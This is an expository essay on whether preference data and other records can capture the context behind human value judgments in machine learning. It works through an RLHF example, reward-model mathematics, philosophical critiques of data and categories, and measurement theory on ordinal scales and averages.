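# Whether Measured Data Can Capture the Full Context of Human Values in Machine Learning

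## How a human judgment becomes training data

Value alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with what people value. Engineers usually collect records of people's choices, judgments and writing rather than stating those values as rules. They then fit a statistical model to the records so that its output in new cases resembles what people approved in old ones. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 articles on the subject and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse and often shallow. It defines value alignment as an ongoing process of expressing and implementing abstract values in diverse contexts.

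A person judges within a situation, meaning all the circumstances, including history, relationships and purpose. A computer receives a record, meaning the symbols someone kept from the situation, such as a rating, a click or a transcript. Context here means whatever in the situation bears on the right judgment, whether or not anyone recorded it. The difficulty is whether records can hold enough context for a system that learns only from them to act well on human values.

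### One judgment and what remains of it

Suppose a woman types to a chatbot, "Help me write to my father and say I won't be visiting him in hospital." The chatbot produces two replies. The first is a civil, final message of three lines that gives no reason. The second is a warmer message that proposes a phone call instead, followed by a note telling the woman that, if she is unsure, even a short visit might matter to her later. An annotator, someone paid to compare such replies, marks the second as better.

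The record of this event contains the woman's prompt, the two replies and the annotator's choice. Nobody wrote down how the father treated her as a child, whether he is dying or recovering from a knee operation, or why she turned to a chatbot instead of her sister. The annotator's reasoning is missing too. The annotator may have pictured a busy daughter or a frightened one, and may have decided based on the phone call or the note, but the recorded choice would be the same.

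The case is invented, but OpenAI collected data in much this way for InstructGPT, its 2022 language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in unusual detail. About 40 contractors judged replies to prompts that other people had mostly written. OpenAI asked them to infer what the writer of a prompt intended, and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor's reading could differ from the user's intention. They also filtered out prompts that contained personally identifiable information, so they might have removed a prompt from a woman who named her father and his ward. At one stage contractors had to say whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people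 would use the reply.

The contractors' instructions for the final evaluations include an example similar to the hospital message. Under these instructions, a helpful reply does not assume extra context. If a user wants a polite answer to an email, for example, the model should not invent the excuse that she is busy but free next weekend. The rule is sensible because it keeps the model from making up a family for the woman in the hospital message, but the annotator can still imagine one.

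### From the record to the model

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue text but does not yet answer questions reliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model that, given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", produced the right name followed by jumbled fragments of web-page text. Developers then train the model in several further stages, together called post-training. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to score well according to a second model that represents human preferences. Lambert lists RLHF alongside two other methods in use today, fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable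 results, such as mathematics. RLHF is the stage for qualities that are hard to quantify, which surely include the tact of a refusal to a sick parent.

For InstructGPT, contractors first wrote answers of the kind OpenAI wanted, and engineers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four replies yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Records of which option a person chose are called preference data. The engineers used these records to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number.

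The step from a choice to a number rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every item *i* has a hidden strength pᵢ greater than zero, and that the probability of a judge preferring *i* to *j* is *i*'s share of their combined strength:

P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Now write each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rᵢ):

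P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Lambert points out that only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A score of 4 therefore shows only how a reply compares with other replies, not how good it is on its own.

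In a reward model the score is a function r(x, y) of the prompt x and the reply y. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen reply) − r(x, rejected reply))

If the two hospital messages start with equal scores, the loss is 0.69, and it falls to 0.13 once the second message scores 2 points higher. Training makes many small adjustments of this kind across the whole dataset. The score r(x, y) includes nothing about the woman beyond what she typed, so if two women type the same sentence, the same replies get the same scores even if their fathers acted differently.

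*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the formula can accommodate a noisy or unreliable labeller. On that reading, each reply has one true strength, and choosing the weaker one is an error. But suppose 88 of 100 annotators choose the second message. Its best-fitting lead is about 2 whether all 100 imagined the same family and some made mistakes, or 88 imagined a loving father and 12 a violent one. Researchers use the term "hidden context" for facts that influenced a judgment but are missing from the record. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of their disagreement came from mistakes and how much from imagining different situations.

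Some interfaces ask how much better one reply is than another, on a five- or eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, developers commonly discard that detail before computing the loss and keep only which reply was chosen and which was rejected. Meta used preference strength when it trained Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

In the last step the language model writes replies to fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, without any human labels. The reward model scores the replies, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so as to increase, on average,

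r(x, y) − β log(π(y given x) / π₀(y given x))

Here π is the probability that the model now assigns to the reply, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this step, and β sets how strongly training penalizes drifting away from the earlier model. Through the reward model, one annotator's mark on one daughter's request can influence what other people read when they ask about their own parents. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

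Later methods change the training procedure more than the information in the data. Direct preference optimisation, for instance, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Many teams have also replaced some human annotators with AI judges, but a judge that receives only the prompt and two replies has no more information about the father than the contractor had.

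### Other kinds of record

Comparisons are one of several sources of training data, and each leaves out different parts of the hospital case. Pretraining text provides the most context. Memoirs, novels and advice columns describe estranged parents at length, including the history that makes a refusal understandable. But these texts are about other families, and training a model to predict the next word does not identify which of their many attitudes should guide a reply.

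Ratings attach a number, or a thumb up or down, to a single reply. The rater needs some standard, and people who use the same word for it may have different standards in mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. An annotator who wants support for the woman will favour the warm message, while one who wants something she can send at once may favour the short one. Ghafouri and colleagues also note that the standard procedure assumes that people have a preference about the replies, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers a true signal when people disagree. They find this plausible where one reply is clearly better, but doubt it for contested judgments, where annotations can be unstable.

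Surveys collect people's general views without reference to a particular reply. The woman might strongly agree that adult children should visit sick parents and still have good reason to stay away from her own. Behavioural traces are recorded without asking the person anything. Lambert mentions time spent on a page, closing a tab and repeating a question to the model. If the woman closes the window after the second reply, she may have sent the message or given up on it.

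### When a record is enough

The dispute over whether data can capture human values concerns two claims. The claim of relevance is that data omit something that matters to the judgment. The claim of irrecoverability is that no further data could supply it. Both are stronger than the claim that data omit something, which is trivially true because every record leaves out irrelevant details, such as the colour of the curtains on a hospital ward.

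Both become easier to test with a definition. A record is sufficient when no two situations that share it call for different judgments. In symbols, let R(s) be the record of a situation s, and J(s) the judgment that s calls for. The record is sufficient if, for any situations s and t,

R(s) = R(t) implies J(s) = J(t).

When each record contains everything needed to determine the right judgment, there is a rule linking records to judgments for a learning system to find. Such a record can be very short. "What is 17 times 24?" is enough to determine the correct answer, because the answer does not depend on who is asking.

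The hospital record fails the test because the same record can fit two cases with different right choices. In one version, the woman's father beat her throughout her childhood. She broke off contact ten years ago, her brother has been pressing her to come, and she has reached her decision with difficulty. She needs the short message, because the note about a visit would reopen that decision. In the other version, she is close to her father, who has days to live. She has dreaded hospitals since her mother died in one, and she half hopes that somebody will ask whether she is sure. She needs the second reply. Both women typed the same sentence and the chatbot offered them the same two messages, so their records are identical. Adding annotators would give a more exact average of their guesses about her, but it would not distinguish the two women.

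A reply can be wrong because of facts that nobody disclosed, even if that seems unfair to whoever wrote it. A stranger who had read only that sentence could recommend the second message and deserve no blame, but the first woman would still receive the unwelcome note. Sufficiency concerns what the situation calls for, not who is at fault. A reply that asked each woman what she wanted the message to achieve might suit both, but it would work by adding her answer to the record.

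Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, treat a prompt as a partial specification of what the user intends, which leaves the annotator to infer the rest. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who calls a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. They argue that many requests for a preference, perhaps most, call for judgments that are not basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor asked it. They built a dataset of more than 20,000 items in which the same prompt and replies appear with different contexts and the preference reverses. One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, where one context favours facts about nutrition and history and another favours the effects on the food industry. GPT-4 Turbo generated the items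 to a design that required reversals, so the dataset shows that it is easy to construct cases where the prompt and replies don't settle the preference, but not how common such cases are among real prompts.

An experiment on personal advice comes closer to ordinary use. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money that contained no personal details. Another language model rated the safety of each reply on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once with the profile of a particular user. For highly vulnerable users, the profile lowered the rating of identical replies from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users of low vulnerability, replies scored between 5 and 6 with the profile, so the missing details mattered least for the people least at risk from bad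 advice. The researchers had not validated the rating model against human ratings on a large scale, and they warn against relying on the exact size of the differences. The effect had the same direction for all three models in both domains, which supports the claim of relevance.

In the same study, a longer written record supplied context that a shorter one lacked. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to the prompts, chosen either because professionals thought them relevant to safety or because users said they would be likely to disclose them. Neither choice fully closed the gap. Although this can look like evidence that the missing context is irrecoverable, the judge that detected the danger was given a written profile, which is also data.

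A longer record does not guarantee a better reply either. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for the use of remembered preferences, gives models a stored preference that should guide the answer in one situation but not in another. Eight models, writing their own answers, used the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of the pairs analysed. One model's record showed that the user liked pour-over coffee. In a situation that called for making do with coffee from an urn, the model advised the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. The model had the relevant facts, so a bad reply does not by itself prove that the record was insufficient.

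Irrecoverability is therefore a much stronger claim than relevance. One pair of situations that a given record fails to distinguish, such as those of the two daughters, is enough to show relevance, but showing irrecoverability requires such a pair for every record that anyone could make. If "could" means what is practical, the claim is often plausible, because the woman may not want a company to know about her childhood and, as the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues, data are stripped of context so that strangers can use them. The claim is harder to establish in principle. Its defender has to show that, however long and candid the transcript becomes, some further fact could still reverse the right reply, and that no recording of that fact would settle the matter.

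## The argument that data leave context out

A dataset can omit context because somebody collected it carelessly, which better collection would fix. Several philosophers and historians make the stronger claim that data omit context because of what data are for. C. Thi Nguyen's *The Limits of Data* (2024), an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, is a short, accessible version of this argument. Nguyen begins with machine learning researchers who wanted to build a system that made good art and used hours of engagement on Netflix as their measure of it. When he objected that such hours might measure addictiveness, they answered that they would use any large dataset with a better measure if he could show them one. He thinks such a dataset is very unlikely ever to exist.

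Writers on classification, scientific data and computing have reached related conclusions by other routes. Put together, the case runs like this:

1. Institutions and machine learning systems need data that people can use without sharing the situation the data came from.
2. Making data usable in that way removes what only people in the situation could understand.
3. Pooling data requires categories, and a category discards the differences among the things inside it.
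4. No record describes a situation completely, and nobody can list in advance everything that will turn out to matter.
5. Every record of a human judgment is therefore partial.
6. Records of human judgments are therefore not enough for a system to act well on human values.

No single author asserts all six lines of the argument. Nguyen's position is much weaker than the last line, because he wants people to keep using data alongside other methods.

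### The price of portability

The historian Theodore Porter describes information as communication between people who do not know each other and so have no personal basis for shared understanding. Nguyen builds on this with an example from his own teaching. He gives every student essay a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. In the comments he can respond to each student's aims, discussing originality with a student who is trying to be original and prose style with one who hopes to be a journalist. He can also say things that only someone in the class would understand. The letter grade contains none of this, but a registrar can average it with other teachers' grades, which is impossible with comments, and a law school that has never heard of Nguyen can use the average. His first principle is that data become portable and can be added together by losing sensitivity to context. This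 loss would remain even if every teacher graded fairly, so he distinguishes it from the familiar problem of biased samples.

Porter's *Trust in Numbers* takes an older example from the Polish economist Witold Kula's history of land measurement. A "hide" was the amount of land that would sustain an average family. To measure in hides, an assessor had to know how fertile the soil was, how many fish and deer the place supported, and how all this might change in a drought. Measuring in acres requires no such knowledge, so a distant official can check the figures and add them up. In Nguyen's retelling, societies tended to switch from hides to acres when large central bureaucracies replaced local government. The new measurements no longer showed whether a family could live on a piece of land.

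The hide was not neutral local knowledge, however. James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), also draws on Kula and agrees that officials could not have combined local measures into one statistical series. But he denies that those measures aimed at objective accuracy. Aristocrats, clergy, merchants and artisans had competing interests in how a measurement came out, and the practice of measuring reflected their relative power. A measure that keeps its local context can therefore also reflect local injustice. Portable statistics have a moral problem of their own. In Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, an interviewer raises it with Porter by quoting his book's observation that American philanthropists in the early twentieth century used statistics to learn about people whom they often did not care to know.

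Nguyen separates accuracy from "mechanical objectivity", which a procedure has if anyone with the right training gets about the same result from it. A breathalyser is mechanically objective because any officer using it will get roughly the same reading. But the law is meant to prevent impaired driving, and some drivers are impaired below the 0.08% blood alcohol limit while others are fit to drive above it. Agreement among the people who apply a measure, whether they are police officers or annotators, is therefore weak evidence that they have measured the thing that matters.

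The premise about portability holds to varying degrees, because how much context is lost depends on who has to understand the data. Data made by and for specialists in forensic medicine can rely on their shared training. The sociologist Jennifer Lena describes a case at the other extreme, in which Congress, worried about favouritism at the National Endowment for the Arts, imposed ticket sales as a measure that every citizen could understand. This measure left out everything that an expert in jazz or experimental theatre could have contributed.

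Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, argues in a short comment on the essay that the trade-off exists only if "data" means something aggregated from many people in many contexts. He says that looking at one person in one context recovers the nuance. He would also gather all types of data and look for patterns instead of sorting people into classes, though he adds that he is not really disagreeing with Nguyen.

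Downes is right about many cases. If the woman in the hospital case had also given the chatbot ten years of her diary, it would have had much of the context the annotator lacked, and nobody would have had to standardize the diary to match other people's. But the chatbot learned how to respond to such a diary partly from comparisons pooled from many annotators. His objection therefore holds more strongly for what a system reads about a person than for the standard by which it learned to reply.

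Data about one individual also depend on choices somebody made before collecting them. Melanie Feinberg, in *The Myth of Objective Data*, imagines a team that uses smartphones to measure how much local residents move. Participants must describe their gait as smooth, bouncy or semi-bouncy, and the form gives them no way to express doubt. Nobody on the team has thought about people who walk with prosthetics. The researchers devise a correction that accounts for 80% of the variance between phones, and over time they forget it was partial. One participant's step count depends on these decisions just as the total does. Nobody can gather "all types of data", because somebody must decide what the phone will count.

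### Categories and what they forget

Nguyen asks his readers to imagine a census form on which people describe their racial identity in their own words. Nobody could tabulate the answers without sorting them into categories, either by printing a list of boxes on the form or by coding the answers afterwards. He relies on Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification systems and their consequences, to explain what sorting does. It preserves the differences between categories and discards the differences within them. The census answer "Asian" distinguishes a respondent from someone who ticked "white", but it does not show whether she is Korean, Filipino or Khmer, because the form's designers decided in advance not to record that difference.

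People who design categories have particular purposes in mind. The International Classification of Diseases, which governments use to compile statistics on deaths, has separate categories for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment. For falls in nature, it has one category for cliffs and another for everything else, including haystacks and trees. Bowker and Star think these categories reflect the priorities of an urban, industrial society. Nguyen generalises the point in his second principle, that every classification system represents some group's interests. He also applies it to the targets of machine learning, such as a measure of student success chosen by administrators. Practical limits shape categories as well. Early death records could list only as many causes as the form had lines, and adding a new cause meant persuading hundreds of national offices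 to change their paperwork.

People also adapt to the categories. In *Socializing Data*, Diane Coyle (2022) observes that the gross domestic product (GDP) framework placed household work and nature outside "the economy". Governments then designed policies to raise GDP, and people responded to the incentives. A system trained on records of their behaviour would learn from responses that the measure had already influenced.

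None of these writers proposes to do without categories. Bowker and Star write that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", which they consider inescapable and dangerous but not inherently bad. Problems arise when people forget that somebody invented the categories for a purpose. In *The Bondage of Data Tyranny* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), a reply to Nguyen, a researcher at Rockefeller University defends categories more strongly. The researcher argues that a fixed voting age treats citizens equally under the law, even though some 15-year-olds are brilliant and some 45-year-olds are foolish. This is a serious point in favour of crude records, because an official with discretion to assess each voter's maturity could use it to exclude opponents.

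The reply is less convincing on the point that context is lost because databases store everything as ones and zeros. A computer stores a novel the same way and can reproduce every word. Context is lost when someone decides which answers a form will accept, and a designer who notices a damaging omission can often add a category. Categories do discard differences, but we can't conclude from this alone which of those differences anyone needed.

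### Data as evidence for a question

Saying that data "leave out" context suggests that each item of data records part of the world, with fixed content and fixed gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Research and Big Data* calls this the representational view. On this view, a teacher who counts her pupils and writes the number in a register has captured a feature of reality, and later researchers only have to find the correct interpretation.

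Sabina Leonelli (2015), in *What Counts as Scientific Data?*, rejects that picture, drawing on her work on how biologists store and share their results. On her relational view, an object counts as data if someone treats it as potential evidence for a claim and people can pass it around. A colony of genetically engineered mice, a photograph, or a blood sample can all be data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tourist's photo of a plant, which becomes data when someone uses it to study the region's plants and stops being data if it loses that role.

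Leonelli has two main reasons. Researchers often run an instrument without knowing which phenomenon the results will document, so representing a known phenomenon cannot be what makes the results data. The same results can also support claims about several phenomena. She adds that data are much less stable than the representational view implies, since curators change the format and medium of data that move from a laboratory to a database and then to another laboratory, and these changes can affect what the data can be used to show. Like Nguyen, she treats portability as essential to data, but she emphasises the skill needed to make data portable, while he emphasises the context lost in the process.

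If Leonelli is right, a record is complete or incomplete only for a given question. The annotator's mark in favour of the warmer hospital message is decent evidence about which replies annotators tend to prefer, but the same mark is poor evidence about what this particular woman needed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect such marks as evidence of what annotators prefer, then train a model as if they were evidence of what a particular person needs. A critic can object to that inference without holding that the data themselves are defective.

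The relational view does not add information to a sparse record, though. The two daughters in the hospital case leave identical records, and no reinterpretation can tell them apart. Somebody has to supply more information, perhaps as what the philosopher Nora Boyd calls an "enriched line of evidence", which keeps data together with an account of where they came from and how people processed them. For a preference comparison, that account might include the annotator's instructions and a note of the family she had imagined. The note would help a researcher interpret the annotator's choice, but it would not describe the woman's own family.

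### Situations too large to describe

Adding more information can never make the description of a situation complete. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes (1969) started from this limit in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, where they tried to design a formal language in which a program could reason about its actions. They define a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. The universe is too large to describe completely, so a program can have only some facts about a situation. McCarthy and Hayes express these facts through "fluents", functions that take a situation and return a value. For example, the fluent raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s.

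Their idea gives a simple way to write down what a record is. If someone records the values of n fluents, the record of a situation s is the list

R(s) = (f₁(s), f₂(s), …, fₙ(s)).

If every fluent has the value yes or no, n fluents allow at most 2ⁿ possible records. Twenty such facts about the woman and her father allow 1,048,576 records, but a family's circumstances can differ in far more ways than that, so some different situations must share a record. Records are therefore partial, and this conclusion does not depend on any claims about bureaucracies, markets or the interests of those who design forms.

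McCarthy and Hayes still treat the missing context as more facts of the same sort. Paul Dourish argues in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004) that this misunderstands what context is. He was writing about computers built into everyday objects. Their designers wanted them to respond to their surroundings, and defined context through lists such as "location, identity, environment, and time". Dourish identifies four assumptions behind the lists: that context is information, that designers can specify it in advance, that what counts as context stays the same from one occasion to the next, and that context is separate from the activity it surrounds.

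He replaces each assumption, arguing that a fact is context only in relation to some activity, that its relevance can change during the activity, that each occasion has its own context, and that the participants produce that context through what they do. When two people are discussing a book, where they sit is background until one of them remarks that the place is too public, and then it becomes the topic. In the hospital case, the woman's brother has no bearing on her message until she mentions that he will be reading it aloud at the bedside, and a designer could hardly have prepared a field for that.

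The modest lesson from Dourish is that nobody can list the relevant facts beforehand. This is persuasive, and it counts against any dataset that has a fixed set of questions. Dourish also suggests that social meaning may by its nature resist encoding in a technical system, but his own sources give some reason to doubt this stronger claim. He relies on Harvey Sacks, the founder of conversation analysis, who studied fragments of real conversation to work out how speakers make things relevant or unremarkable. Sacks could do this because the fragments preserved what the speakers had done. An analyst needs some familiarity with the speakers' culture to interpret them, but a sufficiently open-ended record can evidently contain context that nobody had specified in advance.

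### Whether free text escapes the argument

Free text is the obvious candidate for a record of that kind, and language models learn from enormous amounts of it. A letter, a memoir or a conversation with a chatbot has no preset categories, so the objection to categories does not apply to it directly. Part of the objection about portability also weakens. Nguyen says that thousands of written comments would be nearly unusable to an administrator, and Bowker and Star say that categories get lumped together partly because people have limited storage and attention. A language model can read thousands of comments without first turning them into grades.

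But free text contains only what people write down, and they leave out what they think is obvious. Dourish gives the example: "I saw an accident on my way to the bank this morning." The listener does not ask whether the speaker is the sort of person who visits banks, or whether accidents can be seen from the street. Conversation would be impossible if speakers had to spell out such things. A model trained on a great deal of text has a fair chance of filling these gaps, because most people in a community know what is missing. It has no similar way to learn what only one family knows. The woman may leave out her father's violence because she is ashamed of it, or because it has been so much a part of her life that she does not think to mention it, and the model cannot learn from other people's memoirs that her father was violent.

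Some knowledge is hard to put into words. McCarthy and Hayes note that people cannot express in ordinary language what they know about recognising a particular face. A nurse's sense that a patient wants to be left alone may be similar. But the face example also shows a limit of the argument, because computers have since learned to recognise faces from photographs without anyone describing the skill in words. Knowledge that people cannot write down may still be learnable from another kind of record.

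Developers reintroduce the categories when they turn text into a training signal. Nguyen can write whatever he likes in the notes box of his university's grading system, but the university computes averages from the letter grades, so the results that senior administrators see leave out the notes. Preference data work the same way. The prompt and replies are free text, but only the annotator's choice is passed on to training. Even written explanations are reduced in this way if the developer converts them into a score for reinforcement learning, since the algorithm needs a number to increase.

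It is possible to calculate how narrow this channel is. A choice between two replies conveys at most one bit of information. A strict ranking of nine replies is one of 9! = 362,880 possible orders, so it conveys at most

log₂(362,880) ≈ 18.5 bits,

slightly less than four letters picked at random from the alphabet. Had InstructGPT's contractors ranked nine replies to every one of their 33,000 or so prompts, all their rankings together would fit into about 76 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph on a phone. A small signal can still be valuable, because it selects among ways of responding that the model has already picked up from pretraining. It cannot carry the annotators' reasons.

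Those reasons can matter a good deal. Coyle points out that a machine learning system needs an explicit objective, whereas democratic politics often leaves objectives implicit so that people who disagree can still act together. In her example, officials have at various times allocated public housing by need and by likelihood of paying rent. These aims conflict, but many of the same families would receive a home under either. Two annotators can similarly agree on the warm hospital message, one because it might reconcile a family and the other because it sounds polite. The record of their agreement does not determine which aim a model should pursue when the two conflict.

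The argument that data leave context out is strong against the labels that developers attach to free text, but weaker against the text itself, especially text that a user supplies about her own life.

### From partial to insufficient

Even if every record is partial, as the premises establish, it may still be sufficient for acting well. McCarthy and Hayes remark that in practice nobody determines the position or velocity of even one molecule in a sample of gas. People describe the gas by its pressure and temperature, which is all they need for many purposes. Their other example is a Mr. Smith, who receives an offer of $250 for his car. He cannot say what state of mind he would be in after selling it, or how quickly he would get back to his office, but he knows enough to turn the offer down.

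A record is partial if two different situations share it, but it is insufficient only if two such situations also call for different judgments. To conclude that a partial record is insufficient, the argument also needs the claim of relevance as a premise.

Nguyen's best examples each supply the missing premise. One comes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied international efforts against sex trafficking. Governments tracked success by the conviction rate of traffickers. A fall in convictions might mean that a country had stopped enforcing its laws, or that it had reduced poverty and left traffickers with fewer victims. The figure would be the same in both cases, but the two governments would deserve opposite verdicts. A charity's spending on overheads has the same defect, since money for an expert in waterborne bacteria and money for a lavish office both count as internal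 costs. In each example, a critic can name two particular situations that the measure fails to distinguish.

Whether a record is sufficient also depends on the judgment being made, as one would expect from Leonelli's account. A date of birth is enough to settle whether someone has reached the legal voting age, but not whether she has the maturity that the age limit stands for. Likewise, a dataset of annotators' choices might be enough for removing gibberish from a chatbot's replies but not for advising a daughter about her father.

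The relevance premise is often itself a value judgment. Nguyen imagines a policy under which doctors urge patients to cut down sharply on saturated fat. Statistics on heart attacks and longevity would show the benefits, but not the loss of a culinary tradition or the pleasure of a fondue with friends. People would disagree about whether these losses should change the doctors' advice, and more data on the losses would not resolve the disagreement. Testing whether a record is sufficient requires judgments about what matters that do not come from the record alone.

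Dourish's modest claim makes such a test harder but does not determine its result. If nobody can list the relevant facts in advance, nobody can certify that a record will be sufficient for every request people might bring to a chatbot. But a record may be sufficient even if nobody can prove it, just as Mr. Smith's decision may be right although he has not considered everything that could bear on it. Nguyen bases his pessimism on institutions' need to collect data cheaply and at scale, not on a proof that context cannot be recorded. He recommends balancing data with local experts and qualitative methods, and concedes that these introduce personal bias and opportunities for corruption.

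## What the theory of measurement requires of values

A training algorithm works on numbers, so even a record containing all the relevant context would be useless for training until somebody turned it into scores. But numbers can be assigned without representing an amount of anything, as they are on footballers' shirts. Philosophers and psychologists have spent more than a century working out when numbers represent how much of something there is, and their conditions apply to ratings and reward scores as well as to thermometer readings.

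### Numbers and the relations behind them

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members still disagreed when they delivered their final report in 1940. One of them held that a law relating a stimulus to the strength of a sensation was meaningless until someone explained how to add sensations together. Physicists can add weights with a balance. If two objects on one pan balance a third on the other, the third weighs as much as both together. Nobody can add two sensations of loudness this way, let alone two loyalties.

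Stevens, a psychologist who had helped devise the loudness scale that the committee argued about, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that addition was not essential to measurement. He defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and observed that different rules produce different kinds of scale.

Later theorists required more than a consistent rule. In the representational theory, which David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky developed in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), numbers measure an attribute when relations among things map onto relations among numbers. For weight, "heavier than" on a balance maps onto "greater than", and putting objects together maps onto addition. Luce and Suppes write in *Representational Measurement Theory* that any such theory must establish whether an assignment of numbers that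 preserves the relations exists, and how many different assignments would preserve them equally well. They think the critics of the 1940s were right that the physicists' model did not suit psychology, but wrong to conclude that psychological measurement was impossible.

A sceptic about measuring values could make the same mistake, because one kind of scale needs only an ordering. Write a ≽ b for "a is at least as good as b". The ordinal representation theorem states that, for any finite set of options, there is a score f such that

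a ≽ b exactly when f(a) ≥ f(b)

if and only if the ordering meets two conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c.

To prove this for a finite set, we can score each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If a ≽ b, then by transitivity a is at least as good as everything that b is at least as good as, so a's score is no lower than b's. If a is not at least as good as b, then by completeness b ≽ a, so b's count includes everything in a's count and also b itself, and b's score is higher. Conversely, ordering options by numerical scores always gives a complete and transitive ordering, so an ordering that violates either condition has no faithful score. If an annotator prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, for example, f(a) would have to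 be greater than itself.

*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) extends the theorem to infinite lists of options and shows that some larger sets need a further condition. Suppose a person ranks outcomes by safety and considers comfort only to break ties, and both vary continuously. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but it cannot be represented by assigning one real number to each outcome. Moral views that give one value absolute priority can rank outcomes this way. This problem does not arise for a chatbot's replies, because every reply is a finite string of characters and one could in principle list all such strings.

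### What an average assumes

The ordinal theorem constrains the scores very little. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 represent the same ranking of three replies as scores of 1, 2 and 900. Stevens classified scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing or inventing information.

| Scale | What the procedure establishes | Permitted changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling | Footballers' shirts |
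| Ordinal | Order | Any change that preserves order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length |

In his view, a statistic suits a scale if the conclusion it supports survives every change the scale permits. Averages fail this test on an ordinal scale, which permits any relabeling that keeps the order. Suppose ten annotators rate the two messages from the hospital case, the short refusal and the warmer reply, from 1 to 5. All ten give the short message a 3, while six give the warm message a 4 and four give it a 1. The short message averages 3.0 and the warm one 2.8. Relabeling the five points as 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 keeps their order but raises the warm message's average to 3.4, above the short message's unchanged 3.0. Averaging the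 original labels assumes that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 1 to 2, although nobody asked the annotators whether those steps were equal.

The median rating, by contrast, favours the warm message under both sets of labels. Averages are also safe to compare if one message has at least as large a share of ratings as the other at or above every point on the scale, because no change in the spacing of the labels could then put its average below the other's. Here the short message has more ratings of 3 or above and the warm message has more of 4 or above, so which has the higher average depends on the spacing.

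Happiness researchers face this problem when they compare groups using survey answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2016) shows that the problem remains even if everyone reports their happiness perfectly and uses the answers in the same way. In one example, 20% of group A choose the bottom answer, 60% the middle and 20% the top, while in group B the shares are 19%, 53% and 28%. The usual method fits a bell curve to each group, with 0 and 1 as the boundaries between answers. This gives group A an average happiness of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.59, and group B an average of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.68.

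Group B seems happier. But if happiness is only ordinal, one may replace every level X with −exp(−2X), which keeps all the levels in order and stretches the differences among unhappy people. For a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the new average is

−exp(−2m + 2s²).

This comes to about −0.74 for group A and −0.76 for group B, so group A is now happier on average. Bond and Lang prove that such a reversal exists whenever the two fitted curves have different spreads, as they almost always do in large samples.

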